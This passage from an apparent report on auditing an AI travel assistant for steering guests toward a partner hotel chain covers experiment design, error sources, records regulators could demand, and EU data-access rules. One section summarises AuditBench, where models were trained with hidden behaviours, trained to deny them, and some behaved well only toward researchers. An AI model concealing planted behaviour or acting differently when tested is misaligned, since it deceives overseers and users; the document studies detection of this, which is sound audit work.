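2. Let chance decide which of the two the assistant names, and keep the wording equally neutral for both.
3. Let participants accept, ask for another hotel, search elsewhere or give up, and record what they book.
4. Afterwards, show them both hotels with prices and ask whether they would switch.

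*f₁* is the share of the first group who book with the chain, and *f₀* is the share of the second group who do. If the true values are 60% and 15%, about 140 people per group would be enough to measure the difference to within ten points. The third step matters because Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look books up online, whereas real customers can look things up. Participants should also spend their own money, or at least keep what they save, since nobody in the book experiment paid for a choice. Adding two groups that hear an enthusiastic recommendation would separate the effect of naming a hotel from the effect of praising it.

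The auditor needs to control what the assistant says, so this experiment needs a copy built through an API or a convincing imitation. With the company's own assistant, the auditor can recruit travellers and record what the assistant named and what they booked. But the travellers who were offered the chain may be the ones who already liked it, which would make *f₁* − *f₀* too high.

Both estimates in the calculation are uncertain. Suppose the audit finds a shift in picks of 10 points, give or take five, and the experiment finds that *f₁* − *f₀* is 45 points, give or take ten. The chain then gains about 4.5 bookings per 100 requests, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 7. Knowing *f₁* − *f₀* exactly would only narrow that interval to between 2.3 and 6.8, so extra effort is better spent on measuring the picks.

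That holds only if people follow the steered picks as often as the ones in the experiment, where the two hotels were equally good. They may be less willing to book a room that costs much more. The auditor should repeat the test with the chain's hotel priced 10% and 20% higher. If the difference between *f₁* and *f₀* drops from 45 to 20 points at the price gap found in the audit, the same 10-point shift moves only 2 bookings in 100.

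## What outside tests cannot show, and what company records would add

Suppose the auditor has run all of these tests and found that the travel assistant names its partner chain more often than unaffiliated assistants do. A regulator would also want to know whether the partnership causes the gap and whether the company wanted it. The auditor couldn't determine either from these tests, even with ten times as many requests.

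### Five claims an audit might make

The table runs from the claim that usually needs the least evidence to the one that needs the most.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Where the hotel audit stands |
|---|---|---|
| The picks differ from a benchmark | Repeated answers, an interval and a benchmark chosen in advance | Supported: 35% against 24% |
| A named feature causes the difference | Random assignment of that feature, or a test that switches it on and off | Open, because only the company can switch the partnership off |
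| Users are worse off by their own criteria | Requests with a known best option | Supported for simulated travellers: 30 of 100 lost their best match to the chain, and only 10 of 100 lost it to an independent hotel |
| People's decisions change | An experiment in which chance decides what the agent names to real people | Supported for a copy of the assistant, but not for the real one |
| The company intended it | Instructions, contracts, test results and messages from inside the company | No evidence |

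An auditor can support a claim lower in the table without the ones above it. Someone who asks for the cheapest room and gets one that costs €40 more is worse off, whatever the cause. A company can also intend to steer and fail, for example if its model doesn't follow an instruction to favour a sponsor. The auditor should report each claim separately. Here the audit supports the claim that the assistant names the partner chain unusually often, sometimes when another hotel would suit the traveller better, but not the claim that the company sells its recommendations.

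### What a larger sample cannot fix

More requests reduce random error but leave any error in the benchmark untouched. If *b* is the benchmark's error and *SE* is the standard error of the measured gap, the typical total error is

$$\sqrt{b^2+SE^2}$$

If the unaffiliated assistants' missing price data makes the correct benchmark 30% instead of 24%, the benchmark is off by 6 points. With 200 requests and a standard error of 2.5 points, the total error is √(6² + 2.5²), or 6.5 points. With 20,000 requests, the standard error falls to 0.25 points, but the total error is still 6.0 points.

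Outside tests also can't show why an option is never recommended. If an independent hotel, the Birch, suits a request best but never appears in 1,000 answers, the auditor can't tell whether the assistant rejected it or never found it. Each case needs a different remedy, because a better data feed won't help a hotel that the assistant already finds and rejects.

Hidden instructions cause a similar problem, because other causes could produce the same rate of 35%.

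Simulated users can reveal only so much because their accounts have little history. An account the auditor opened last week has no bookings from 2023 and no old remark about loyalty points. If the assistant names the chain to 35% of new accounts and 50% of long-standing customers, testing a thousand more new accounts will only make the 35% estimate more precise.

The company may also treat auditors differently from customers. Auditors often use automated browsers, fresh profiles and changing internet connections, all of which a company can detect. It might send suspected bots to a cheaper model to save money, or give them cleaner answers to deceive auditors. Human testers with established accounts reduce this risk but can't rule it out.

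### Which records would settle each point

| Open question | Record that would help | What an auditor could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant consider the Birch? | The candidate set at each stage, with the reason for every exclusion | Whether the gap arises in retrieval or in selection |
| Why did a chain hotel win? | Selection scores, or everything the model received before it answered | Whether equally suitable hotels had equal chances |
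| Did anyone tell the assistant to favour the chain? | Every version of the system instructions, with dates | Whether the rate rose when the wording changed |
| Does the company earn more from the chain? | Contracts, commission rates and the data fields that reach the agent | Who gains, and whether payment could affect the pick directly |
| What would happen without the partnership? | Logs of experiments on real users | The effect of switching the partnership off |
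| Do customers get the same treatment as test accounts? | Picks by account age and history, with any bot flags | Whether the audit's results apply to customers |
| Did the company intend the shift? | Test reports, internal messages and launch decisions | What managers knew when they chose this version |

Some of these records may not exist, because a language model can name a hotel without scoring each candidate. In that case, the company can rerun saved requests with all mentions of the partnership removed. If the chain's rate falls from 35% to 29%, those mentions account for six percentage points. The rerun would not measure any preference the model learned in training, or any advantage the chain gained before the model received the list.

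An experiment on real users would capture more. If the company hid the partnership from a random half of requests at every stage, the difference between the halves would be close to the quantity that Qiu and Mei define. The experiment would still leave out the effects of training, unless the half with the partnership hidden also used a model trained without the partner's data.

Experiment logs can also be the best evidence of intent. Suppose the company tested two versions of the assistant. The first named the chain in 24% of answers and satisfied 82% of guests, and the second named it in 35% and satisfied 79%. If managers saw both results and launched the second version, which earned more commission, they knowingly accepted that it steered guests toward the chain, even if nobody wrote that down as the goal. If they never measured the chain's share, carelessness is a more plausible explanation.

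### Haupt's protocol for companies

Haupt proposes a procedure that a company could use to demonstrate that it doesn't favour its own options. It rests on the definition described earlier, which lets affiliation affect a pick only through the predicted outcome for the user. For each request, the company logs the options it surfaced, their affiliations, the selection rule and predictions in force, the features the rule used directly, and what the user did next. It then takes three steps:

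1. Measure how closely each feature is associated with affiliation, and publish a threshold. Features above the threshold may enter the prediction of how well an option will do, but not the selection rule itself.
2. Randomise placement for a small share of traffic, such as 0.01%, and use the results to build accurate predictions. If that isn't feasible, the company can look for outside events that changed an option's placement without otherwise affecting its outcome.
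3. Check whether the declared rule, with these predictions, fits the picks the company actually made across all its traffic.

The company publishes the results as a "Non-Preferencing Card". The card would be much stronger evidence than a promise of neutrality, but the company makes most of the important choices, so an outsider still has a lot to verify.

The screen's threshold determines which features the company can use directly in its rule. In the earlier example of 100 hotels, 16 of the chain's 20 were quiet, compared with 32 of the other 80, so the correlation between being quiet and belonging to the chain is 0.32. A threshold of 0.3 would exclude quietness, and a threshold of 0.4 would allow it. The screen also tests features one at a time, so several features that each pass could together identify the chain.

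The random sample may be too small. If the travel assistant handles a million hotel requests a month, 0.01% is only 100 requests, and a random choice among suitable hotels would name the chain in about 20 of them. If 80% of those guests were satisfied, the 95% margin of error would be about 18 percentage points. With a year of data it would still be about five points. A company with fewer requests would need to randomise a larger share of them to get the same precision.

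The proposed measure of the predictions' accuracy is also weak:

$$\text{CalErr}_r=E\left[\left(\mathbf{1}\{R=r\}\,(Y-\mu_r)\right)^2\right]$$

Here *Y* is 1 if the user was satisfied and 0 otherwise, *μᵣ* is the predicted rate for placement *r*, and **1**{*R* = *r*} is 1 only for options in that placement. Suppose the chain's hotels satisfy 80% of the guests who get one as the pick. For those picks, predicting 80% gives an average squared error of 0.16, and predicting 85% gives 0.1625. The company could overrate its partner by five percentage points with almost no effect on the published measure. A checker should compare predicted and actual satisfaction directly, for the chain and for its rivals.

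The logs cover only options the company surfaced. If the assistant drops the Birch before making its shortlist, the company could pass all three steps without anyone noticing. An agent's logs should therefore start with retrieval.

A checker should also confirm that the outcome reflects users' interests, that the affiliation field includes commercial partners, and that the declared rule is the one used for customers. If an agent makes no explicit predictions, the company could build a separate model to supply them, but it would then have to show that the agent's picks follow that model. A high enough fit would be reassuring, but finding no mismatch in a small sample would not.

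The auditor can check the company's logs against the answers it saved during the outside test. If the auditor sent 1,000 requests without telling the company which ones they were, all 1,000 should appear in the logs with the same picks the auditor saved. Missing entries would cast doubt on the rest of the logs. If the logs flag most of the auditor's requests as bot traffic, that would suggest the outside audit didn't measure what customers receive.

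### Searching a model for planted behaviour

A company could also let the auditor examine the model itself. To find out how much this helps, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtle self-promotion or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour.

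An investigating agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on every model with each set of tools.

| What the investigator could do besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's message | 53.2% |
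| Write the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Push the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to the model's internals. They worked because a second model wrote many varied prompts for them; without those prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat. But consumer apps don't usually offer the access these tools need. Even the chat-only investigator could write system instructions, which an auditor using the travel assistant's app can't do.

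None of the tools that read or changed the models' internals matched the best three tools overall. On the models that were easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more effectively not to confess, they lowered it by almost four points, partly because they could distract the investigator. Models that the researchers had pushed towards honesty often confessed to problems they didn't have.

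Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, much as a system might treat testers and customers differently. Chatting with the models rarely exposed this, and tools for examining their internals didn't help. When the investigator had two of these models write the user's messages, they often invented users from Anthropic, and the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs with one model and 14 of 16 with the other.

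These were research models, so the percentages don't estimate the chance of catching steering in ChatGPT. All 56 started from the same model, and a behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to find than one that develops in ordinary training. But the investigator had to guess what was hidden, which is harder than testing a suspicion about one hotel chain. To test that suspicion, the company's records would probably be more useful than the model's internals, because a contract, or a filter that removes hotels before the model receives the list, leaves no trace inside the model.

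### Legal access in the European Union

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, after OpenAI declared at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The most useful of these duties for auditing recommendations are independent audits and data access for researchers.

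| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | The rules on data access for approved researchers take effect |
| 31 August 2026 | The Commission designates ChatGPT |
| January 2027 | OpenAI's additional duties and the first audit period begin |
| About January 2028 | Latest date for the first audit report |

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the audit dates. The first audit period starts four months after the company is notified of its designation, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that start. Later audits take place at least once a year.

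OpenAI will choose and pay the auditor but may not interfere with the audit. It must provide the necessary data, documents, test systems and access to staff. The regulation also allows tests on the live service, including scraping, and suggests sampling the different groups that personalisation creates. It counts even an unintentional error in a company's test environment as a misstatement. Comparing the test environment with the live service could therefore expose the kind of special treatment that an outside auditor can't rule out.

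But these audits assess compliance with the Digital Services Act, which isn't the same as measuring steering. Auditors are supposed to base their criteria on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor its own compliance. They can criticise those benchmarks and still reach a positive conclusion. Auditors could therefore clear OpenAI without anyone comparing its product picks with those of unaffiliated agents.

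It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but doesn't always do so. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must assess. In The Next Web's view, the designation doesn't cover the conversational part of the service. The designation is therefore more likely to cover a product recommendation based on a web search than one the model generates without searching.

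Researchers can ask a company directly for data that is already public, or apply through a national regulator for restricted data, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media commission. Coimisiún na Meán is the regulator for ChatGPT. Public data may add little to an audit of agents that present one option, since most people's chats are private.

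Restricted data could add much more. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) gives examples such as results of A/B tests (experiments that compare versions of a feature), data used to personalise recommendations, users' engagement histories, advertising prices, and the prices and characteristics of goods. These would help answer several of the open questions about the hotel audit. The examples don't include system instructions or commission contracts, but the list isn't exhaustive. Commercial concerns don't automatically justify refusing access, though they can lead to stricter conditions, such as analysing the data only in a secure environment.

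Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. They must also show that their project concerns a systemic risk in the EU or a company's efforts to reduce one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues include consumer protection in online purchasing among these risks, so a study of steering could plausibly qualify, though a suspicion about one recommendation probably wouldn't be enough.

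Researchers and regulators have little experience with this route so far. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May and were still assessing them. Most applications concerned social media. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the research group AlgorithmWatch was using its access by September to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism.

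OpenAI will also have to publish a repository of its advertisements. An auditor could use it to identify advertisers and check whether their products' choice rates rise after they start buying ads. A rise wouldn't prove that the ads caused it, because companies often advertise a new product just as reviewers begin to write about it. Results from an experiment that randomly switched ads off would better test OpenAI's assurance that ads don't affect answers.

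### Options in the United States and the United Kingdom

The United States and the United Kingdom both have laws that could apply to steering. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that US authorities can use the Federal Trade Commission Act against deceptive advertising, and Haupt includes the United Kingdom among the places that restrict self-preferencing. But a ban on certain conduct doesn't by itself give outside researchers a right to a company's records.

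In a US lawsuit, a court can order a company to hand over internal documents that researchers might never obtain, including contracts and messages that bear on intent. But somebody has to bring a case first, and the documents may stay confidential. The results of an outside audit could help justify such a case.
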